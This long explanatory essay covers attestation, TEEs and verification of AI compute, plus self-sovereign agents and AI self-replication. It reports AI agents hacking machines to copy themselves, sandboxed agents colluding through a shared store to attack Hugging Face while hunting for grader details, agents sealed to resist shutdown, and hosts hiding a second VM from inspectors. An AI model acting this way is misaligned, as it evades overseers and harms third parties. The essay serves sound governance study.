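Intel has proposed a standard format for this kind of statement. A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, according to Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. It uses two identifiers. One is permanent and belongs to the processor. The other, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), belongs to the whole machine and changes after a factory reset. Flashbots describes the steps:

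1. The cloud provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. When the machine first boots, it generates a PIID. Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The provider checks that those processors are in its inventory and signs an endorsement of the PIID.
4. A verifier compares the PIID in an attestation document with the endorsement.
5. When the provider sells or retires the machine, it resets the PIID or revokes the endorsement.

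A reset also helps after a key theft, because a document forged under the old PIID no longer matches a current endorsement. But the scheme fails if the provider forgets to reset or revoke a machine it sells. An endorsement names a machine's owner but not the building that houses it, so the verifier has to know how well that owner protects its machines. Smaller hosting companies can sign endorsements too, which gives tenants more choice but leaves verifiers with more owners to assess.

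POE does not cover the host's software. A provider, or an insider at one, could run a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed machine and use it for a side-channel attack. Rezabek and colleagues therefore suggest combining POE, which identifies the owner, with DCEA, which checks the hypervisor.

The tools are at an early stage. The first version of Intel's POE Generator, which the moderator Benny_Intel announced on Intel's community forum, extracts the identifiers but does not yet create signed endorsements.

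None of these location checks replaces securely linking the attestation to the connection. In a relay attack, the genuine attestation comes from the approved agent's machine, which may well be on the list and have a valid endorsement. *TEE Anchor* argues that proof of who owns the machine can also stop relaying, provided that an attacker needs physical access to steal the TLS key. If a software bug leaked the key, the customer would again receive a genuine attestation from a guarded data centre while sending bank details to the altered agent.

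## How a host could run only approved software

An attestation document describes only one TEE. Even a genuine, recent document tied to the right connection contains nothing about other software on the same machine or on the machine beside it. To show that it runs only approved software, a host would have to prevent all other software from running, or at least make that software detectable.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

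Apple built such a system for one of its own services. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Its servers have to read each request in plain text. The alternative is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays encrypted, but according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) it did not yet scale to large language models. Apple instead tried to control all the software that could touch a request. Apple describes the process for servers with its own chips:

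1. During manufacture, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the keys in the server's Secure Enclave, which is a separate security processor and not an enclave in the AWS sense.
2. When the server starts, secure boot admits only Apple's operating system, a reduced version of the one on iPhones and Macs.
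3. The Secure Enclave loads a "trust cache", a list of the code that may run. Apple signs the list and approves it for that particular server, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
4. The operating system runs only code on the list. It also stops programs from generating new machine code as they run, which would be a way round the list.
5. Administrators have no remote shell (a command line they could use from elsewhere), no debugging tools and no general-purpose log. Only logs and performance figures that Apple specified in advance can leave the server.
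6. The user's device sends nothing unless the server's certificate is valid and its measurements are in Apple's public log.

Steps 2 to 4 keep unapproved programs off the server, like a secure boot that extends to applications. If someone defeats those protections or installs a different operating system, the server would still run, but step 6 would keep it from receiving requests.

Apple also planned for an attacker who secretly compromises a single server. An outside company relays requests to hide users' IP addresses, and the machines that distribute the requests never learn who sent them, so the attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server. Each device also encrypts its request for only a few servers, so the compromised server can read only a small share of the traffic.

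Apple provides tools that let outsiders examine the published releases by running a simulated server on a Mac. The releases are mostly compiled programs, and Apple publishes source code for only some of the parts that matter most to security.

All these measures protect the people who send requests to PCC. They don't restrict what Apple does with its other servers, because users' devices don't send data to those servers. Apple could run any program on them without breaking a promise to PCC's users, so a regulator who wanted to know everything running in Apple's data centres would need further evidence.

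### The same service on Google's machines

In 2026 Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, on servers with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company does not rely on confidential virtual machines alone. Apple includes the firmware, the host and guest operating systems, and the application in the trusted computing base. Its promises to publish the software and exclude administrators apply to all of them.

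Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware that belongs to the service. For components that could leak user data if someone compromised them, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who stole an Intel key should therefore be unable to forge the whole attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview period over the summer.

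This arrangement comes close to a rented cloud that runs only approved software, but the tenant, Apple, decides what is approved. Google has to run host software that passes Apple's checks. A host that wanted to restrict its tenants would instead have to check the software they run.

Running only approved software would be harder for AWS than for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), because Apple approves software that it wrote itself. No company has to reveal secrets to another to get a release approved, and Apple loses no customer if it refuses one. PCC also has a single purpose, so its servers can do without a shell or programs that generate code. AWS's tenants run databases, games, scientific simulations and AI agents on many different operating systems. They often need to log in and change things, and common programs such as web browsers and Java runtimes routinely generate machine code.

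### What a rental cloud would have to do

Adding this check to enclaves looks like a modest change. The Nitro Hypervisor already calculates PCR0 from the image, so AWS could have it compare the result with an allow-list and refuse to boot any image that isn't listed. The altered version of the company's agent would not start in an enclave. Its owner could still start it on the parent instance, so AWS would need an equivalent check for every kind of machine it rents out.

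A host can usually hash an ordinary virtual machine's disk image before launch. With a confidential virtual machine, the tenant may have encrypted the disk, so the host sees only ciphertext. In that case, the host would have to start the machine without a network connection, demand an attestation document that covers the operating system and the application, and shut the machine down if the document failed the check.

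A launch check achieves little if the tenant can log in afterwards and install another program. The host could therefore approve only images that block unapproved code, as a PCC server does, but many tenants could not work with such an image.

The list would also need constant updates, because every security patch changes the measurements and tenants rebuild their own software many times a day. If the tenants of a large cloud submitted a million new builds a day, reviewing each for one minute would take about 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. A one-minute review would also miss a well-hidden backdoor. AI models could do much of the reading, but they would need access to the tenants' code.

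A host could reduce the work by approving something broader than an exact image:

| What the host approves | Work for the host | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact images | Review every build | Whatever an approved program loads later |
| Signing keys | Vet every developer | Anything an approved developer signs |
| A base system that limits the programs inside it | Review the base system | Any program that stays within the limits |
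| Everything except a list of banned images | Collect the hashes of banned images | A banned image with one byte changed |

Approving a base system seems the most practical of these options for a cloud with private customers, because customers could still change their own programs freely. The base system could, for example, limit which network addresses a program may contact. But the host would then control only the behaviour that someone had thought to limit.

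Under any of these schemes, approving an interpreter or inference engine in effect approves every script or model it can load, but tenants could do very little AI work without them. A host might approve a special interpreter that accepts only signed scripts and an inference engine that loads only listed weights. That would suit a fixed service, but many AI agents write new scripts as they work, and nobody can review those in advance.

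### Privacy, freedom and control of the list

If the host insisted on reviewing the code, tenants would lose part of the secrecy that TEEs give them. A tenant could instead show the code to an independent auditor, who would sign its hash, and the host would see only the hash and the signature. The host could still compare the hash with those of published software and find out which tenants were running, say, a version with a known security flaw.

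Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible failures, and argues that rules about how software handles data can protect privacy better than inspecting the data. In the proposed system, every request to an AI model would pass through measured software that checks access rights, applies safety filters and keeps an audit log. If a filter flagged a conversation, the system could send it to a second private system for a decision. Users could prove their age with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. An auditor would examine the code and its attestation without reading anyone's messages.

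This is a good answer to the claim that control requires surveillance. It is less convincing as a guarantee of safety, because it depends on the filters recognising dangerous requests. In the guardrail experiment described earlier, Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe messages.

An allow-list would also slow tenants down and limit what they can run, even if the reviewer never misuses what it learns. Tenants can currently start a new program within minutes without asking anyone, but with a list they would have to wait for approval. Audits would be hardest on small companies and researchers with unusual software. The large hosts also sell databases and AI services that compete with their tenants' products, and a host could use an allow-list to force its customers' choice of software, as Schoen feared in 2003.

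If each host kept its own list of approved software, a tenant refused by one host could look for a more lenient host. A government or an industry body could prevent this with a common list, but whoever kept that list could then remove a program from every participating cloud at once. Cloud tenants could not replace the list with their own, as PC owners can with the default secure boot lists.

Requiring several organisations to sign each approval could limit the list-keeper's power. A public log of every addition and removal could also help, because a secret exemption or a political ban would leave evidence. A right of appeal would also matter, but the law would have to provide it because cryptography can't.

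An international agreement would also raise the problem of whose hardware to trust. Gloria Z thinks governments would probably not accept an agreement that relied only on chipmakers from one country, because a chipmaker could certify keys used to sign false attestations.

### The second virtual machine

Suppose that a host agreed to an allow-list and let an outside inspector check it. Gloria Z divides the inspector's task into three parts. The host's declarations of what it runs must be accurate, the declared work must follow the rules, and the declarations must be complete. Attestation helps with accuracy and compliance but does little for completeness, as a simple evasion shows:

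1. The host starts an approved virtual machine, which produces a correct attestation document.
2. The hypervisor starts a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with an unapproved model and no monitoring.
3. The inspector asks the approved machine for a new attestation and receives a correct one. Nobody asks the unapproved machine for anything, because the inspector doesn't know it exists.

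The approved virtual machine can't report the other one, because the hardware isolates them from each other.

Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how much a host could do with a small hidden share. The example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The host conceals 1% of this capacity, equal to 100 GPUs:

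100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The target of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. The post rounds the time to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. GPUs rarely reach their full speed, and at 40% of that speed the host would need 289 days. If the host could hide 10% of the data centre, it would need less than 12 days at full speed.

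An inspector who accounts for 99% of a large data centre could still miss an unapproved AI agent, because an agent could need much less hardware than a training run. It might fit on one server, or on a fraction of an ordinary processor if it called a model elsewhere.

### How many machines to inspect

An inspector doesn't have to examine every machine. Suppose that 1% of the machines run unapproved software and the inspector chooses 300 at random. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on a compliant machine, so the chance that all 300 are compliant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

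1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result is almost the same for 10,000 machines as for a million. It changes a great deal with the share of violations and the quality of the inspections:

| Machines with unapproved software | Inspections | Chance that an inspection detects it | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 100% | 26% |
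| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100% | 95% |
| Any share | Any number | 0% | 0% |

The last row applies if an inspection only requests an attestation document from the approved virtual machine. The inspector could do this on every host in the building and never find the second virtual machine. A useful inspection has to cover everything on the host.

The inspector must also choose machines unpredictably. A host that knew where the inspector would look next could shut down the hidden virtual machine and restart it afterwards. The inspector needs a full inventory too, because a random selection can't include a machine that the host left off the list.

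### Accounting for the rest of the machine

The most direct remedy is to attest the whole machine, including the hypervisor. If the approved hypervisor can start only virtual machines on the allow-list, the host can't start a hidden one without running a different hypervisor, which would have a different measurement. DCEA, the scheme for proving a machine's location, already measures the hypervisor, and Apple includes the host's operating system in its checks on Google Cloud.

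Every machine in the building would have to attest in this way, and its hardware would have to be secure. Both conditions are hard to meet when the host is the suspect, because the host has the physical access that DDRop and similar attacks require.

Other proposals measure how much work the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines compute accounting as verifying how much AI computing power a host uses and showing that declared work explains a high fraction of it. In the example above, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. The hidden 1% is 72,000 GPU-hours, which the host could describe as repairs, idle time or inefficient software. The inspector would have to distinguish actual repairs, idle time and inefficiency from hidden work.

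*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the hardware produce a receipt for each job without revealing the job's private details. A developer could use these receipts to show that no job contributed to a forbidden training run and that all the jobs together used the data centre's full capacity. The operator of a cluster for scientific simulations could use them to show that its chips had done no AI work in a given month.

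A host can still cheat by overstating how much computing power an approved job needs and using the excess for something else. Recomputation is meant to catch this. The inspector reruns a random sample of the declared jobs and compares the results and the resources used. To keep the model and data private, the second run can take place in a confidential virtual machine or a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such a data centre "a tall order". It also says that determined cheats could defeat many of the other methods, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to spread across sites.

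Some evidence can come from outside the chips. Training and inference have different patterns of power use and network traffic, so meters might reveal a training run in a data centre that had declared only inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating how much power the declared jobs would have needed if they ran efficiently, then comparing that with sensor readings. It also suggests matching each physical pattern to a declared job. Gloria Z is unsure how finely such signals can distinguish between workloads. A single AI agent among thousands of legitimate programs would probably not stand out.

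*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the data centre's network connections. The gateway would hash and timestamp everything that entered or left, and the host would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. The design does not rely on attestation of the host's own chips. The gateway would not record data that someone carried out on a disk, so guards or cameras would have to watch for that.

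Gloria Z also describes a challenge that tests what is in the GPU's memory. The inspector demands the result of a quick calculation on the approved model's weights. If the host has replaced that model, the GPU can't load the right weights in time to answer. A correct answer in time is evidence that the approved model is in memory, but a GPU with spare memory might hold both models.

More detailed monitoring can weaken privacy. A processor's performance counters could help an inspector compare declared work with actual work, but CounterSEVeillance used the same kind of data to recover cryptographic keys.

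Chip licensing would limit computation directly. The chip would contain a counter and the public key of a licensing body. The body would sign a licence for that chip, valid for a certain amount of computation or until a certain date, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. A hidden virtual machine would draw on the same allowance as the declared one, so the host couldn't gain extra computing power by concealing it.

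A licence of this kind limits how much work a chip can do but not which software it runs, so an altered agent could run on a licensed chip just as the approved one could. To control software too, the licensing body could require the whole machine to pass attestation before each renewal. It would then have the same power as the keeper of a shared allow-list, and an outage or a political dispute at one organisation could stop chips around the world.

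These ideas are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-machine attestation | A second virtual machine on an attested server | Apple is introducing it on Google Cloud for its own service |
| Compute accounting | Large amounts of undeclared work | Proposed |
| Recomputation | False descriptions of declared jobs | Researchers have tried TEE-based protocols with a small model on a CPU |
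| Power measurement | Undeclared training in a data centre that declares only inference | Proposed |
| Traffic gateway | Network traffic that no declared job explains | Outline design |
| Chip licensing | Computation beyond an agreed limit | Proposed |

Whole-machine attestation is the only method in the table that could identify a small unapproved program. The others mainly limit how much computing power a host can hide, so they are better suited to detecting a large training run than a single agent.

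### Chip-security law in the United States

US lawmakers have so far paid more attention to where chips are than to what software runs on them. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

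The act then became part of the annual defence bill, whose final House text came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists two companion measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December.

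Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the committee approved in March, which may differ from the December text. It requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an audit. The main deadlines run from the date the act becomes law:

- Within one year, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as this is practicable.
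- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits are optional and only "periodic". If a company can predict an audit, it can move the evidence beforehand. The 95% figure assumes random inspections, so it would not apply to audits a company can predict.

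In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a later MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act. Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this.

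Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The company now requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it to prove where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

The tool and the act's tracking requirement could supply the inventory that random inspections and compute accounting need, but neither would identify an unapproved agent on a GPU in an approved building. The committee's version allows but doesn't require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants this to be mandatory because the records could later help verify a treaty.

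Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that another provision in the December bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This would affect who may rent a machine, but accepted tenants could still choose which software to run.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A host would then need permission for chips running a hidden virtual machine as well as for those it declared.

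## When an enclave shields autonomous software from its host

An allow-list works only if the host can find out what its tenants are running. A TEE makes that harder, because it keeps the host from reading or changing a tenant's program. Some developers of AI agents have also used a TEE to keep themselves from reaching an agent's passwords or money after launch.

An early example is TEE_HEE, an agent that began posting on X (formerly Twitter) on 29 October 2024. Its builders came from the AI company Nous Research, from Flashbots and from a project called Teleport. In a post about the experiment, Nous Research describes the problem the builders wanted to solve. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had become famous on X that year, relied on a person to copy its output to the site, so followers could not tell whether that person had changed anything. Promising to forget the account's password would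 not have helped, because nobody could check that the person had forgotten it.

### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

TEE_HEE ran in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine. Its program generated the private key for an Ethereum wallet inside the TEE and never sent the key out. The X account was more difficult, because people had created it and X offers several ways to recover a lost password. The takeover worked as follows:

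1. The builders gave the program the password to an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts without recovery options. The program checked that this account had none, then changed the password to a new one that it generated inside the TEE.
2. Using an automated browser, the program logged in to X, changed that password too, and made the Cock.li address the account's contact address.
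3. It removed any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all existing sessions, so that nobody could get in through an old login.
4. It obtained an access token for posting, and from then on posted every 30 minutes.

Right after the password change, the program requested an attestation document containing the account's name. The published code requests this document only after it has taken over an account. A valid document with the right measurements was therefore evidence that no other user could log in, although X itself could still suspend the account.

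### What onlookers could check

Phala, whose software ran TEE_HEE's virtual machine, explains how to verify the document in *truth of AI Agent*. An outside observer checks Intel's signature, then recalculates the value of the register RTMR3 from three published hashes. One is of a configuration file that names the agent's Docker image, which anyone could download and examine.

The evidence had several gaps:

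- The configuration file also contained API keys, so the builders could not publish it. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof that the file had the measured hash and named the right image. The file's other settings stayed hidden, and some of them could have affected what the program did.
- RTMR1 and RTMR2, which normally cover the kernel, boot command line and first ramdisk, were all zeros. Nous Research says that another register, MRTD, covered the whole virtual machine image, which might make up for this. Phala does not explain the zeros.
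- Outsiders could not yet rebuild an identical copy of the operating system image from its source code.
- The language model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully. Anyone who controlled the model could have decided what the agent posted.

The attestation therefore supported a narrower claim than full autonomy. If the hidden settings were harmless, the builders could not log in and post as the agent, but they had still written its instructions. Phala also claimed that hackers with physical access to the machine could not tamper with the agent. A year later, TEE.fail showed that someone with such access can forge TDX attestations.

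The builders could still unplug the single machine that ran the agent. Seven days after launch, the program would also print the passwords to a log so that the builders could recover the account or pass it to another agent. Onlookers could find this recovery rule in the published code. But a month later, the original attestation document would still have had a valid signature, even though people might by then have controlled the account again.

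Thirty-four minutes after the builders announced the agent, someone created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE. Its total value passed $40 million within six hours, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*. Nous Research and Phala both said the experiment had no connection with any token, and Phala added that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to $TEE. The measured code can support that claim about the agent, but it can't show what people did with their own wallets. The builders released the full code about three hours after the announcement, too late for the first buyers to check it before buying. Phala's timeline ends on launch day, a week before the account recovery was due.

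### Self-sovereign agents and the services that host them

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They call an agent self-sovereign if, once launched, it holds its own private keys and makes decisions without human intervention. They found most participants through personal referrals, and most participants were developers or others in the industry. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people build these agents than of how well the agents work.

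One of the developers discussed Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents compete and reproduce. Each agent issues a token on the Solana blockchain. According to Phala, which hosts the agents in TEEs, an agent whose token reaches a total value of $500,000 can produce offspring with altered traits, while failed agents self-destruct. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the project as an experiment in open-ended evolution, the continuous appearance of new forms that biologists observe in nature.

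Phala also sells this kind of hosting to other developers. Its *Build Safe, Private & Autonomous AI Agents* promises that an agent's code, data and memory are sealed from everyone, including its creator, but adds that the developer can deploy a new signed build. If the new build receives the old one's keys, the developer could use it to empty the agent's wallet. Depositors therefore need to know who can approve an update. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his company's key service could require a single key, signatures from several people, or a vote by members of an online organisation.

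### The case for and against sealing an agent

The builders' best argument is that an enclave can protect people who entrust money to an agent. Someone who deposits funds with an ordinary trading agent has to trust its developer, who could take the money or secretly change the trading rules. If only the agent has the key, the developer can't do either, and nobody can bribe or force the developer to do it for them. Giving the developer a way to intervene would undo this protection, because depositors can't know in advance whether the developer will use it to fix a fault or to steal. Secrecy can matter for similar reasons. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises a service for anonymous whistleblowers in which an agent runs inside a TEE.

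The critics reply that the agent may be less reliable than the people it replaces. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them through their input. In Spore.fun, people filled an agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. A TEE does not prevent this, because the false information arrives as ordinary input. If someone tricked a sealed trading agent this way, its developer could see the payments leave on the public blockchain but could not correct the agent's memory or examine it to find the cause.

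*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) adds that responsibility for an agent is spread across model providers, TEE manufacturers, compute networks and token holders, "none of whom can stop it". Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that an agent inherits its resistance to being stopped from the infrastructure. If so, that resistance would not depend on how capable or well-behaved the model is.

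At least some of these agents can be stopped, contrary to the claim that nobody can stop them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* uses Spore.fun as an example, but a developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun had a kill switch that made the server stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. Another participant said most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or API access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent with a wallet still depends on the operators of its models and servers. The critics have a stronger argument about correction, because if nobody can repair a faulty agent, the only remedy is to switch it off.

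Hu and colleagues argue that people can't stop a faulty agent without a kill switch, but that adding one defeats the purpose of the TEE by leaving people in control. The concern about control holds for a switch that also gives someone access to the money. A switch that only halts the agent is less dangerous, although its holder could threaten to freeze everyone's deposits. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to seal the agent's keys, but a weaker reason to remove every way of stopping it.

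Developers may also give up control to avoid legal liability. One told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who enable or profit from such agents should stay liable, especially if they leave out required safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes meeting well-funded people who intend to release self-sovereign agents deliberately, but opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would push lawful agents towards crime. The essay proposes permanent identifiers for agents, so that businesses could refuse those that break the law.

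### What the host loses and what it keeps

Moving an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one removes only some of the host's powers:

| Power over the agent | Does the host keep it? |
|---|---|
| Read its memory, including prompts, passwords and wallet keys | No, unless the host breaks the TEE |
| Change its code or memory while it runs | No, unless the host breaks the TEE |
| See where its traffic goes, how much there is and when | Yes |
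| Measure how much memory and processor time it uses | Yes |
| Delay its traffic or cut its network connection | Yes |
| Stop the machine | Yes |
| Refuse its payment or its next rental | Yes |

In a Nitro enclave, the first two rows depend on AWS's honesty.

The host can always stop the agent, but it has little information for deciding when to do so. Suppose someone rents a confidential virtual machine and runs an altered copy of the company's agent that makes fraudulent payments every night. Unless the host has required an attestation document, it may learn of the fraud only when the bank complains, because the approved agent would connect to a bank too. The host can then shut down the machine or block its traffic, but it can't remove one false memory or cancel one payment.

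Cryptography without a TEE doesn't stop the host from switching a machine off either. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a small agent whose neural-network weights derive from its private key, so that a blockchain rejects any substitute. The agent ran on a Solana test network for 2.36 days. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator of a single host could still halt or seize it.

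### Whether a shutdown is final

Stopping a machine ends one copy of an agent. Whether the same agent can return, with its money and accounts, depends on where its keys are:

| Where the wallet key is | What happens after the host stops the machine |
|---|---|
| Only in the machine's memory | The key is gone, and nobody can ever spend the funds |
| In sealed storage on the machine's disk | The host can restart the agent on the same machine |
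| With a key service that serves any TEE running the approved image | A copy on another host can resume with the same wallet |
| In a backup outside any TEE | Whoever has the backup can spend the funds, with or without the agent |

The first arrangement makes a shutdown final but may destroy depositors' money, so a host might hesitate to use it. The third protects the money, but a shutdown is permanent only if the key service also withdraws its approval of the image.

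Copies that are already running make a shutdown harder. Qu and colleagues distinguish an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server from one that can also start copies of itself. Shutting down the server disables the first, however much money it has. The second survives if it creates copies faster than others remove them:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

If such an agent started five copies a day and hosts removed four, the number of copies would grow by one a day. This could happen only if agents could copy themselves reliably or a human accomplice started the copies.

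One host's refusal also matters less if the agent can easily rent from another. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing power to anyone for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. Each machine's operator can switch it off, but no single operator controls all the machines in such a network.

Attestation can't prove that every copy has stopped, for the same reason that it can't reveal a hidden second virtual machine. One developer Hu and colleagues interviewed called it "technically very difficult" to prove that an agent would never start again.

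### Limits inside the approved image

Sealing an agent also seals any limits that its developer has built into the image. Anyone who has the source code and can match it to the attested measurement can see what those limits are, as with TEE_HEE's seven-day recovery rule. A developer can choose among several kinds:

| Mechanism | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Checks each action against written rules, or reports it to an auditor | Misses harm that the rules don't cover |
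| Stop order | Halts the agent when, for example, three of five people sign | Those people have to notice a problem and agree |
| Automatic stop | Halts the agent when some measured value crosses a limit | The value may be a poor sign of harm |
| Expiry date | Ends the agent's permission to act unless someone renews it | Harm can continue until that date |

Spore.fun's kill switch illustrates the weakness of an automatic stop. It was triggered by a fall in market value, which shows that buyers have lost interest, so an agent that defrauded people while its token rose in price would have kept running.

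A dishonest host could block an order to stop the agent, because the host carries the agent's network traffic. It is safer to make the agent need regular permission to continue. For example, after every hundred payments, the agent could send a nonce to the people in charge and make no more payments until it received a signed reply containing that nonce. Blocking the messages would then stop the payments, and the agent would not need a clock, which the host might set back.

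A small program, separate from the language model, should hold the wallet key and sign payments only while permission lasts. The model must not be able to remove this check. If the agent could run its own code with access to that program, it might disable the check without changing any launch measurement.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a larger version of this separation. Agents would work in attested TEEs, while independent bodies would set the rules and check results before any irreversible action. These bodies could also suspend payments to agents that broke the rules. The paper comes from a foundation whose system has its own token. It illustrates the design with a hypothetical case and does not test it on a running system.

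A limit built into the software image applies to every unaltered copy, on any host. If someone removes the limit, a key service or a depositor can refuse the altered copy, but that copy can still run with its own keys and money.

The developer of a trading agent can therefore allow partial control over it. For example, the image could let any three of five trustees halt trading, after which the program would return each deposit to its owner. Depositors could confirm this rule before sending money. Three dishonest trustees could close the fund but not take the deposits.

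## Whether attestation can constrain autonomous software on rented machines

Even an unaltered agent with built-in limits can do things that nobody foresaw when it was approved. Whether attestation can restrain such software depends on which resources the software needs and whether every supplier of those resources checks its attestation.

### What AI agents have done

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents could break into a computer and set up a working AI model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs. In most of them, the agent and its target were two containers on one GPU server. The researchers told the agent to break in and set up the model, and gave it the target's address. Each target had one planted weakness and none of the defences a real company would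 normally have, such as intrusion detection. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 15%. The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and they copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude run on their developers' servers and could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a success rate of only 6%.

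Palisade also rented four GPU machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and the chain reached the fourth in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The paper describes no attestation check on any of these machines.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. In one experiment, the researchers themselves split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*,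 so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

In another experiment, a model called GLM-5.2 tried to spread a smaller model across eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. GLM-5.2 was not yet copying itself, because the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton explains that the result is an upper bound because the devices' debug port required no authentication. The port therefore didn't check who was connecting or what software they ran.

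The third case was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to test their hacking skills, and unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about how an automatic scorer would grade them.

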